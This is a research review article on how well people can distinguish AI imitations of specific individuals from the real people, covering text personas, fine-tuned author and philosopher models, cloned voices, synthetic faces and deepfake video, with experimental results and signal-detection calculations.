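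Six friends noticed repetition, although the prompt told the model not to repeat its messages. Others noticed that it summed up everything said so far or didn't answer a question directly. Prompted models in IMPersona had a similar problem with tone. In one chat about excuses for missing parties, Claude used "haha" and "ngl" and mentioned a past Christmas party, all of which was plausible for the person it was imitating. The judge still rated it 2 out of 7 because there was "way too much enthusiasm".

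The AI version was also too agreeable. When a friend told it that it was incompetent, it didn't react, though the real man "would've pushed back". This may be partly because the prompt instructed the model to stay on topic, but the models themselves also tend to be agreeable. In *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), AI versions of a company's customers matched the real customers' personality scores to within half a point on a five-point scale, except on neuroticism, and they tended to be polite. The researchers could make them angrier through conditioning. A builder could presumably use the same method to make the AI version of an argumentative person argue more, but a general instruction to be difficult would not specify which remarks that person would let pass.

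Shared memories made the man easier to recognise. One judge recognised him when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The AI version read the same exchange but did not respond to the reference. It seldom invented facts, but it also made little use of the ones it had. When it mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian monument in a New York museum, the judge wondered whether the man had ever been to New York.

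Fine-tuned models in IMPersona made different mistakes, such as jumping between topics or changing their opinion mid-conversation, perhaps because real text messages often respond to something happening outside the chat. Judges did not always mark them down for this. One judge gave 7 out of 7 to a fine-tuned Llama that wrote that it had skipped an insane number of classes, and then that it had skipped none. When the judge mentioned theatre and humanities courses, the model replied "Ew theatre lol" and suggested taking classes together so that it would have someone to skip with.

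In another chat, Llama wrote that it had bought and sold an expensive camera. The judge could not remember the real person being interested in photography, but gave it a 6 because the style was right. This was reasonable, because few people know every hobby a friend has given up.

Judges who asked about the present did better. Shi and colleagues found that questions about the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the partner was and what was happening there, consistently exposed the AI versions. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character, and tricks meant to make a chatbot break its instructions were unreliable. The Super Bowl question may not work for long, since a system connected to a search engine could look up the answer. Asking a friend what the queue in front of them looks like should work for longer, although a system can always invent an answer.

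### Closeness and confidence

Knowing the original clearly helps, judging by the comparison between the volunteer's friends and strangers. Among people who know the original, it is much less clear that the closest do best. Shi and colleagues asked the judges how close they were to the original, how often the two texted each other, how much experience they had with AI and whether they had played such games before. Only texting frequency and AI experience significantly predicted accuracy. Friends and even siblings struggled if they seldom texted the original.

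This makes sense if the judges were relying on style. A brother who sees Anna every day may know her better than anyone but have little idea how she types. People also write differently to different people. Wellyanto and colleagues built an early prototype from the man's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to family, and it was polite and reserved. A prototype that retrieved only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. A friend might therefore reject a perfect copy of how the man writes to his mother.

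In the all-human games, closeness may have helped friends both to spot an impostor and to pass as one. Of the ten groups, the one whose members felt closest to each other was the only one in which every judge guessed wrong, and the next two closest were the only ones in which every judge guessed right. Each group played just three rounds, so this is only a pattern worth testing. In the games with the AI version, closeness had almost no correlation with the friends' choices.

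In the all-human games, judges were more confident when they were right, but they were far too confident overall. On average, they gave an 86% probability that they had picked the right person when they were right and 72% when they were wrong. Across all 30 rounds, their confidence averaged 80%, but they were right in only 57%. When the friends had to choose between the man and his AI version, they were 77% confident on average and right 65% of the time, with no detectable difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. A friend's certainty that they were chatting with the real person is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

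### When nobody is looking for an impostor

The judges in IMPersona knew that their partner might be a machine, and those in the Personal Imitation Game knew that one of the two players was an impostor. Even so, when Wellyanto and colleagues later asked the 20 friends whether they had ever suspected that a player was an AI, 14 said no. Some had noticed the odd behaviour but thought a human friend was overdoing the impression.

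People who receive an ordinary message aren't warned that AI may have written it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email, in a personal or work setting and from someone close or a stranger, and to give their impressions of the sender. Some participants were told that the sender had written the email, some that AI had generated it, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about its origin. Their impressions were virtually the same as those of participants told that the sender had written it, and clearly better than those of participants told that AI had. Yet 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. In The Conversation, Molnar describes the same pattern across two experiments with more than 1,300 people, even among those who used generative AI at least every other day.

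The senders were imaginary, so readers had no familiar style to recognise, and the researchers measured readers' impressions rather than whether they could tell if AI wrote the messages. A real friend might notice something wrong without looking for it. But the results do suggest that people seldom think of AI unprompted, and readers who don't consider that AI might have written a message won't try to judge whether it did.

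Wellyanto and colleagues expect that an AI version that goes undetected in their game would pass more easily in everyday use, where people usually assume others are who they say they are. That seems right for a single message from the friend's own number. It is less obvious for months of open-ended conversation, which they also expect to be a much harder test for the AI. Friends can also check who they are talking to by asking about last year's birthday present or by phoning.

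Constant suspicion would also lead people to accuse real friends. Suppose one in every 100 of Ben's chats with his friends is really with an AI version, and he judges them as IMPersona's judges did. He would wrongly accuse a real friend in about 29 of the other 99 chats, and would catch the AI version a little over half the time. Only about 2% of his accusations would be correct. In practice Ben would become less suspicious if AI versions were that rare, but with a d′ of 0.68 he could make fewer false accusations only by missing more AI versions.

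### What stronger models might change

No published experiment seems to have tested a model from late 2026 with judges who know the person being imitated. The systems described here ran on models from 2024, and two of the three experiments used models small enough for a hobbyist to run. Shi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a small model beats prompting a large one may not hold for current models. Excessive enthusiasm and a tendency to summarize are traits of particular chatbots, and developers can reduce or worsen them through training.

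Some indirect evidence comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit commenters and the forum each one used, but no samples of their writing, and had it write two comments in each person's style. They then showed Opus 5.5 these comments and asked who had written them. The model had rated 166 of the users as familiar and recognised their real comments, and it named the right user from at least one imitation for 74 of them (45%). It never named the right user for the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised.

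Opus 5.5 can therefore imitate some people without being given their messages, at least well enough to recognise them itself. The same model wrote and judged the comments, and a friend might have found them overdone. Exaggerating someone's habits could even make an imitation easier for a model to identify. The method also depends on how much of a person's writing the model has seen, so it would not work well for Anna, who writes mostly to her friends, unless someone gave the model her messages.

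The newest models may also help people detect AI versions. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. But those texts were pieces such as essays, stories and news articles, averaging 751 words, whereas each candidate in the Personal Imitation Game wrote about 100 words in ten minutes.

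## Can readers tell a known figure's written answers from an imitation?

Most people who read a novelist or follow a politician have never met them. They can compare a page attributed to that person with what they have already read or heard, but they can't ask the author about shared memories. Readers in experiments on finished text are in roughly the same position, although one experiment used a company's staff, who knew the imitated person as their boss.

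### Daniel Dennett and GPT-3

An early experiment imitated the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was then alive and took part. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, such as whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. For each question, judges tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that also included four from the model, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

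The researchers took the model's first four answers that met fixed rules, mainly about length, and cut longer ones to roughly the length of Dennett's. Had they picked the most convincing answers by hand, the experiment would also have tested their own judgment of what sounds like Dennett.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, though the researchers had predicted 80%. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well. The remaining 98 judges, ordinary research participants, only had to pick the answer written by a human philosopher, and their results were near chance.

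The experts did better than 51% may suggest, because they had to pick Dennett's answer out of five. In signal detection theory, their score corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, and a judge with that d′ would be right about 77% of the time if there were only one imitation. This calculation assumes that the four imitations were equally convincing, which they weren't. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

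Schwitzgebel and colleagues do not regard the experiment as a Turing test, because participants could not ask Dennett or the model follow-up questions. The experiment also used GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Experts would probably find it harder to distinguish Dennett's answers from those of a current model trained on the same books.

### The chief executive's answers

Employees might be better than a philosopher's readers at spotting an imitation, because they get messages from their chief executive at work. In *The Wade Test*, named after the chief executive in the study, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) trained an AI on his past communications and asked his employees to tell the AI's answers from his.

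A blog post about the research, *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking...*, says the company was a technology firm with 800 employees. The training material included emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers took ten real questions from a session in which new hires could ask the chief executive anything, and got answers from both him and the AI. All 800 employees were invited to judge the answers, and 105 did. About 90% of those 105 had worked there for at least three years.

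Choudhury and colleagues report that employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. According to the blog post, 59% was the figure for all answers together, made up of 61% for the chief executive's and 57% for the AI's. On those figures, employees said "CEO" to 61% of his answers and to 43% of the AI's, which gives a d′ of

z(0.61) − z(0.43) = 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46

This is less than half of what the Dennett experts managed, even against a newer kind of system. The questions may explain part of the gap. A chief executive answering new hires probably repeats things the company has said many times, and any competent colleague could write much the same reply. The Dennett experts could check an answer against his many unusual opinions. The employees were also volunteers, and people who enjoy this kind of puzzle may not be typical of the other 695.

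Employees rated an answer as less helpful when they believed the AI had written it, whether or not it had. The belief may have lowered the rating, or employees who found an answer unhelpful may have concluded that their boss couldn't have written it. To separate these explanations, Choudhury and colleagues ran a second study with a general audience, using public statements by several chief executives and answers from an AI imitating them. According to the blog post, the real statements were answers to questions on earnings calls with investors. This time the researchers labelled the answers themselves, sometimes wrongly. People gave lower ratings to answers labelled as AI even when a chief executive had given them, so the label itself affects ratings.

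### Panellists on *Question Time*

Readers who aren't looking for a machine may even find an imitation more believable than the original. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) draws on *Question Time*, a BBC television programme in which politicians and other public figures answer questions from an audience. The researchers took 520 answers by 112 panellists from episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while impersonating the same panellists.

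The prompt told the model only what was in the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article. It also included the audience's question and an instruction to reply in about 200 words in a conversational tone. The model may also have learned a good deal about the better-known politicians during training.

In June 2024, 948 British adults who believed that all the answers were real rated them on five-point scales for authenticity (how likely it was that the person had really said this), coherence and relevance to the question. One group saw one answer at a time, another saw the real and imitated answers side by side, and a third also read the panellist's biography.

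The imitations scored higher on all three measures. Herbold and colleagues express the gap as a rank correlation, which is 0 if the ratings favour neither version and 1 if every comparison favours the same one. For answers seen one at a time, it was 0.84 for coherence, 0.82 for relevance and 0.55 for authenticity. For answers seen side by side, the authenticity gap shrank to 0.28, and to 0.25 among people who had read the biographies.

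The comparison favoured GPT-4 Turbo, because the panellists were speaking on television while the model produced composed prose. Herbold and colleagues attribute the panellists' lower coherence to the pressure of a nationally broadcast debate, and five participants remarked that the real speakers had had no time to prepare. Anyone's unscripted speech looks untidy when transcribed. Comparing the model's answers with the panellists' newspaper columns would have been fairer, and its lead in coherence would probably have been much smaller.

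The imitations' higher authenticity ratings are harder to explain by tidiness alone, because participants paid attention to who was supposed to be speaking. When the researchers attributed a real answer to a randomly chosen panellist, participants rated it much less authentic than the same answer under the right name. The gap between the misattributed answer and the imitation was even larger. People who said they knew a speaker showed much the same pattern in their ratings as everyone else, but they gave too few ratings for the differences to be statistically significant.

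The study measured whether participants found invented answers plausible when nobody had suggested that any might be invented, which is how most people would encounter a fake quotation. Participants never had to pick out the machine's answer, so the study doesn't show how often they could have done so. Seven participants still became suspicious because they found the answers too coherent.

A plausible answer could also misstate the speaker's views. Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answer. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of these pairs and found that the two answers took different positions in 13, which would come to about 13% of all the imitations. In another 14, the model answered the question and the panellist didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. Authenticity ratings had no notable relation to how closely the content matched.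 A voter could therefore find an invented answer entirely in character and be misled about their MP's position.

### Imitating novelists

Style matters more in fiction, and it is what most literary imitators try to copy. The largest experiment on it, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), compared human and AI imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of something the author had written, then wrote up to 450 words in that style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

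The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe what happened in each one, and trained the author's copy to turn the description back into the passage. A model trained this way can take a description of a new scene and write it as the author would. The researchers kept the test passages out of the training data and confirmed that the models' output did not repeat the books word for word.

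The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of imitations, one written by a human and one by an AI. To judge style, readers also saw the author's own passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style. The table shows how often they preferred the AI imitation.

| Who judged, and what | AI with samples in its prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
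|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality of the writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of the writing | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which make preferences look stronger than percentages do. The trained writers chose the AI text 74% of the time, or a little under three to one, but this appears as an odds ratio of 8.16, which could be misread as a preference of eight to one. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two texts, these odds are reciprocals, so the square root of the ratio gives the odds of choosing the AI text. The percentages for prompted models in the table come from the same conversion.

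Once the model was fine-tuned, the trained writers reversed their preference and chose its writing over that of people with the same training as themselves. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon report interviews with the writers and describe the discovery as triggering an "identity crisis". Some of the writers had lost confidence in their judgement of what good writing is.

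The human passages were also imitations, so nobody had to choose between a page by Atwood and a page by the model trained on her work. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can imitate her better than a talented graduate student can, but not that her readers would mistake the imitation for her own writing. The first round of the Personal Imitation Game also lacked this comparison. Each fine-tuned model supplied just one passage, so a good result for a particular author may reflect one unusually good passage. General readers who had never read the author could judge the style only against the single passage on the screen.

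Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by humans and AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. This result is about preferences for prose in general, and a reader can prefer a passage while knowing that their favourite novelist didn't write it.

Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, did about as badly as people on the fine-tuned passages, flagging only 3% of them, compared with 97% of the passages from prompted models. The high detection rates that researchers report for ordinary AI prose may therefore not hold for a model trained on one author. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of just $81 per author. More text from an author did not make the imitation more successful, which suggests that even writers with few books can be easy to copy.

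### Does it help to ask questions?

Readers would probably be better at spotting an imitation if they could question the author, because they could follow up on odd answers. Two experiments have tested this for the general Turing test by showing transcripts of the games to new judges, who could not ask questions themselves.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students a sample of 500 transcripts, half of them of conversations with humans and half with AI. The students correctly identified which was which 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the interrogators who had held the conversations. But the interrogators were recruited through social media and the students from a university's pool of research volunteers, so the 16-point gap may have been due to differences between the two groups.

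Rathi, Bergen and Jones removed that difference in the repeat experiment, reported in *Judging the Judges*, by recruiting both groups from the same student population and running both parts over the same period. Live interrogators were right in 64% of 616 games and the 50 transcript readers in 60% of 2,500 judgements, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.39). Discriminability (d′) was about 0.81 for the interrogators and 0.69 for the readers.

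The second design is better, so its result deserves more weight. The reported test statistic implies that the true advantage of live judging could be anywhere from about −5 to +13 percentage points. That range nearly rules out the 16 points of the earlier experiment, but it includes an advantage of ten points, which would still be worth having.

The transcript readers had the benefit of someone else's questions, which were probably much the same as the ones they would have asked. Unlike the questioner, they could not choose the questions or see how long each reply took. Neither experiment covers people reading a text without any questioning, such as a politician's statement or a page of a novel.

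Being able to choose the questions should also matter more when the judge knows the person. One student's small talk is about as useful as another's for deciding whether a witness is human, but only a friend knows which shared memories to ask about. Nobody appears to have tested how much this helps by having one group of friends question an AI version and another group only read the transcripts.

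### How an imitation can seem more typical than the original

In both transcript experiments, readers took the most successful AI witness for a human more often than they did the real humans (78% against 58% in the earlier experiment, 84% against 73% in the later one). The experts who preferred a GPT-3 answer to Dennett's own made a similar mistake about a particular person. The British adults who found the imitated panellists more authentic than the real ones did too, in a weaker sense.

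Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that a model could become a "supernormal" Dennett. It might produce his favourite themes and turns of phrase more reliably than he did. Biologists call an artificial object supernormal when it triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural one does, as when a bird neglects its own egg to sit on an oversized dummy.

Readers who compare a fine-tuned model's answers with the author's own are likely to find the model's closer to their idea of the author. Fine-tuning reinforces whatever recurs in the author's books, which pulls the model's answers towards the middle of the author's range, but the author has no reason to stay there. A philosopher who has explained his view of free will a hundred times may give a short answer, try a new example or concede a point.

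Suppose a newspaper columnist ends six columns in ten with a joke, and an AI version of her does so nine times in ten. Ben, who knows she likes to end with a joke, reads ten columns by each. He takes every column that ends with a joke for hers and the rest for the AI's. He is then right about six of her columns but only one of the AI's, or 7 out of 20, which is worse than guessing. If he did the opposite, he would be right about four of hers and nine of the AI's, or 13 out of 20. Ben is right about her habit, but to tell the columns apart he needs to know whether she is more likely than the AI to end with a joke.

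Readers of public figures have seldom seen AI imitations identified as such, so they have had little chance to learn how these differ from the person's own writing. What they know of the person may also be very close to what the model knows. In the *Question Time* study, one group of participants read the same Wikipedia paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had received. An answer written to fit that paragraph was bound to match their expectations, even when the real panellist would have said something they didn't expect.

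People may be able to learn to interpret these clues in the opposite way. In the 2024 transcript experiment, the students became more accurate as they went on, although nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they began by checking for formality and correct grammar, but later came to treat misplaced slang and excessive informality as signs of a machine. The students in the later experiment did not improve as they went on.

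Learning of this kind also works only while the imitation has habits that readers can notice. The trained writers in Chakrabarty's experiment marked down passages from prompted models partly because they were full of clichés. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on an author's books, clichés no longer measurably explained the writers' choices.

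## Can people tell a cloned voice or face from the real one?

Listeners may detect an AI version of a person by how it sounds as well as by what it says. A friend who gets a voice message from Anna may wonder whether the voice is hers, and also whether a human spoke at all. Researchers often study both questions as deepfake detection (a deepfake is a synthetic recording or picture of a person). But a clone can sound like Anna and still sound artificial, or sound human but not like her.

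People can recognise a familiar voice across a wide range of sounds. Anna sounds different with a cold, on a bad line or when she reads aloud, but her friends still recognise her. A clone with a faint metallic edge may fall within that range, and they would then hear both that the voice is Anna's and that a machine produced it. The reverse can also happen, as it can in text, when a clone sounds human to any stranger but does not sound like Anna to her sister.

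### Same speaker, or real speaker?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a tool from ElevenLabs, using two short recordings of each person. One group of 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be AI-generated. A separate group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated.

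The median listener in the first group answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, and for 83% of the pairs that matched a real clip with that speaker's clone. Listeners were not answering "same" to everything, since the median was only 11% when the clips came from two people with similar voices. The clones were still imperfect likenesses, because about 59% of listeners answered "same" for all the real pairs from one speaker, but only 27% did so for all the pairs that included a clone.

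The second group correctly labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which means that they took 39.2% of the clones for real. Their discriminability was therefore

d′ = z(0.674) − z(0.392) = 0.451 + 0.274 ≈ 0.73

This is close to the 0.68 that IMPersona's judges managed against the best text imitation of someone they knew.

With longer clips, listeners were more likely to say that two clips from one speaker matched, and better at telling real voices from AI. Longer clips give listeners more speech from which to recognise the speaker and more chances to notice something wrong.

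Spontaneous speech seemed to help too. When 30 new listeners judged another set of clips, their median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted answers. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so Barrington and colleagues could not separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. In the main experiment, every listener correctly classified the same six clips, all of them real recordings with mouth clicks, background noise and many "um"s. The clones of unscripted answers were generated from automatic transcripts, which may have left out some hesitations and made the clones sound unnaturally smooth. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, which seems sensible, although they tested recordings, not conversations.

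Identity is harder to judge when the recordings come from different occasions. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played 1,290 listeners pairs of clips of 100 American public figures, taken from interviews and podcasts. Listeners judged two genuine recordings of one person to be the same speaker 69% of the time, and 59% of the time when a clone made with Cartesia's Sonic 3 replaced one of the recordings. They judged two different people of similar age and background to be the same speaker 26% of the time. Tang and Groh made each clone from the recording it replaced, so most of the ten-point drop probably comes from what the clone failed to reproduce.

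A clone accepted 59% of the time looks much worse than one accepted 83% of the time, but the real recordings also did worse here. One way to compare the experiments is to ask how far the clones got from a different person's voice towards the speaker's own:

Tang and Groh: (59 − 26) / (69 − 26) ≈ 77%

Barrington and colleagues: (83 − 11) / (100 − 11) ≈ 81%

The two results are closer than they look, though the comparison is rough because the first line uses averages and the second uses medians. Both also come largely from people who didn't know the person they were judging. Tang and Groh's speakers were famous, but listeners failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four in 78% of judgements.

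A cloned voice can differ from the original without sounding artificial. AIP Publishing reports that the researchers Patti Adank and Han Wang found voice clones easier to understand in noisy surroundings than the people they imitated. *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?*, from the Acoustical Society of America, reports that a commercial system copied six healthy voices far better than six that were rough, strained or breathy. A clone of a hoarse speaker might therefore sound human but too smooth to be that person.

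### Realistic, but not more real than people

Viewers sometimes judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than they do photographs of real people, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices. In October 2024 they used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 40 English speakers, each from about four minutes of recorded speech. They also used it to generate 40 voices that belonged to no real person, matched to the speakers for gender and accent.

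Fifty listeners in Britain heard the human voices mixed with the invented ones. They labelled 81% of the human voices and 41% of the invented ones as human. Their average d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was 1.30, where zero means they could not tell them apart at all. Another 50 listeners heard the same human voices mixed with the clones, and labelled 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones as human. Their d′ was 0.10, which was not distinguishable from zero.

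The clones therefore sounded about as real as people did, whereas hyperrealism would require them to sound more real. Listeners did rate a few clones as more real than the person they copied, though each voice spoke only one sentence. Lavan and colleagues suggest that hyperrealism may be harder to achieve in speech because a voice, unlike a photograph, changes from moment to moment.

The clones may have beaten the invented voices because each clone started from a real person's speech, with that person's rhythm and pronunciation. An invented voice started from little more than a setting such as "young, female, British". But the two kinds also came from different ElevenLabs tools, and one tool may have been better.

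Listeners judged 81% of the human recordings to be human when they were mixed with crude invented voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when they were mixed with more convincing clones. Good fakes made listeners more likely to doubt real voices. Lavan and colleagues then played all of the voices to a third group, who labelled 72% of the humans, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices as human. The same clones had scored 12 points lower in the earlier experiment.

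Doubt about real voices also seems to have grown over time. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Choong, 2026) collected judgements from 1,768 people on speech from 138 systems and compared them with a 2021 study of older systems. Listeners caught fakes about as often as before (71.2%, against 72.9% in 2021), but they correctly accepted only 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. These percentages imply that d′, a measure of how well listeners distinguish real from fake, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. Listeners seem to have become more suspicious and so rejected more real speakers. If they had remained as trusting as before, the better fakes would presumably have fooled more of them.

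Listeners distinguished ElevenLabs clones from real voices with a d′ of 0.73 in Barrington and colleagues' study but only 0.10 in Lavan and colleagues', and editing probably explains much of the gap. Lavan's team removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, human or cloned, and used only sentences read aloud. This tests the voice itself more fairly, but it removes the untidy details that helped Barrington's listeners identify real speakers. An ordinary phone call is closer to Barrington's recordings, though a poor line may hide some of the same details.

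The broadest estimate comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. As *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports, average accuracy for audio was 62%, but this figure rested on only eight results and had a wide confidence interval. The average also combines results for generators of very different quality. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that most listening tests use short, neutral clips without the urgency or appeals to authority that a fraudulent caller would use.

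### Strangers' faces

In tests with photographs, the synthetic pictures usually show people who do not exist. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 people real faces and faces from the website Generated Photos, all in grey and cropped to an oval without hair. Participants classified about 65% of each kind correctly. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a much larger test, in which 50,444 people correctly classified 76% of synthetic pictures and 74% of real ones. Those pictures included full figures and group scenes, which give a generator more chances to make a mistake than a portrait does.

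Sulimani's participants had also taken a memory test, in which they rated some of the faces for attractiveness, then saw pairs and tried to pick the face they had seen before. They were right more often when that face was AI-generated (73%) than when it was real (67%), and Sulimani and colleagues suggest that AI faces may be easier to recognise. But the difference seems to come more from a tendency to pick AI faces, whether or not participants had seen them, than from better memory for them. When one face was real and the other AI-generated, participants were right 80% of the time if they had seen the AI face and 58% if they had seen the real one. When both faces were of the same kind, they did better with real faces (75%) than with AI ones (65.5%).

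People who are good at spotting fake faces don't seem to be much better than others at spotting fake voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, asked 172 young adults to classify 40 faces and 40 voices as real or synthetic. The synthetic faces came from the image generator Adobe Firefly, and the voices were Lavan's recordings and clones from 2024. Participants correctly classified 65% of the faces (d′ = 0.85) and 54% of the voices (d′ = 0.20). Skill with faces accounted for only about 2% of the variation in skill with voices, and the relationship fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

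The experiment could easily have missed a stronger link between accuracy on faces and accuracy on voices. Most participants were close to guessing on the voices, so much of the difference between their voice scores was luck, which would not correlate with their face scores. Clones that were easier to detect would give a better test. Confidence carried over almost completely from faces to voices, although it was a weak guide to accuracy for faces and practically no guide for voices.

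We can't infer much from this about a fake picture of Anna. A viewer looking at an invented face can judge only whether the face and the photograph look plausible. Anna's brother can also judge whether the face looks like hers, so he could catch a fake with flawless skin if the generator has closed the gap between her front teeth. That should make fakes of people the viewer knows easier to catch. But he has also seen her tired, sunburnt and badly lit, so he may blame a small error on the photograph.

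### Does knowing the person help?

In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with celebrities. The researchers uploaded photographs of 100 celebrities to ChatGPT, which used the image generator DALL·E to make a new picture of each in a different pose. Each of 115 participants saw half the celebrities in real photographs and half in AI images, with the celebrity's name on the screen. Participants decided whether each picture was real, then rated how familiar they had been with the person's face.

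Overall, participants were right 52% of the time, with a d′ of 0.10. The table shows estimated accuracy for people at the two ends of the familiarity scale.

| Picture | Least familiar with the face | Most familiar with the face |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 59% | 79% |
| AI image | 34% | 29% |
| Even mix of the two | 47% | 54% |

Familiarity raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, with all of the gain on real photographs. People who knew a face well were more likely to accept any picture of it, including a false one. Kramer and colleagues suggest that knowing a face makes people tolerant of variation, which helps them recognise it in a poor photograph but also leads them to overlook small errors.

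Celebrity faces are also a special case. Participants knew these actors mainly from films and publicity pictures, and the generator had probably trained on many of the same pictures. Anna's brother has seen her in person for years, and a generator would have far fewer photographs of her to copy. Both differences should make it easier for him to detect a fake picture of her, but we can't tell from the celebrity experiment how much easier.

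People who know a speaker seem to hear something in a cloned voice that strangers miss. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and they gave higher ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the original.

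Rosi and colleagues think that cloning software may smooth out accents and speaking styles, bringing them closer to what most listeners prefer. The clone would then sound pleasant to a stranger but less like the real person to a friend. But the ratings are of the speaker's qualities, and a friend might prefer the recording without realising that the other voice was a clone. The ratings therefore do not show how often friends would recognise a clone on the phone.

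In Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI*, a journalist reports that his mother couldn't tell his cloned voice from his real one, even though he used early cloning tools. This is only one case, but it shows that knowing someone for years doesn't guarantee you can tell their voice from a clone.

### How the brain responds to a cloned voice

Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, taught 25 people in the laboratory to recognise four men by voice, face and name, until they got at least 80% right. The next day, in a brain scanner, the participants heard one of the men speak and then judged whether each of 12 further clips came from the same man. They were right 87% of the time when the clips were real recordings and 69% when the clips were clones.

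With clones, listeners rejected the right man (29%) about as often as they accepted the wrong one (30%). The clones seem to have lost some of what distinguishes one man's voice from another's, because if they had only sounded odd, listeners would mostly have rejected them. Listeners could still follow the words. When asked whether two clips contained the same sentence, they did almost equally well with clones (89%) and recordings (90%).

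The scans showed that the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was less active for clones than for real voices, but only when participants were judging who was speaking. The auditory cortex was more active for clones, and Roswandowitz and colleagues think this may reflect the extra processing needed to interpret a degraded signal. They speculate that a real voice is rewarding because it matches what the listener has learned to expect.

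The difference in brain activity doesn't show that the brain detects fakes that the listener doesn't notice. Participants performed worse with the clones, so some of the difference may come from uncertainty about the answer. The researchers describe the regions as sensitive to clones, not specialised for detecting them, and other alterations to a voice might have the same effect. The clones came from SPROCKET, a program that was competitive in 2018, and participants rated them as clearly less natural than the recordings. A current clone might produce a much smaller difference.

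Listeners trained on a voice for one day also know it less well than a friend would. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) describe personally familiar voices as "better resolved in the brain" in the title of their paper on brain responses. Lavan and colleagues likewise expect that a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to someone who knows the voice well.

### Video

Video lets viewers compare the voice with the face and the lips with the words. Barrington and colleagues note that viewers did only slightly better than chance in some experiments on videos of people talking, but scored 80% or more in a large 2024 experiment by Groh and colleagues on fabricated political speeches. People who only heard those speeches did worse than people who saw the full video. The speakers were politicians whose faces, voices and opinions many viewers already knew. Kramer and colleagues note that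 familiarity has helped more with deepfake videos than with the celebrity photographs in their own study, perhaps because sound and timing supply extra clues.

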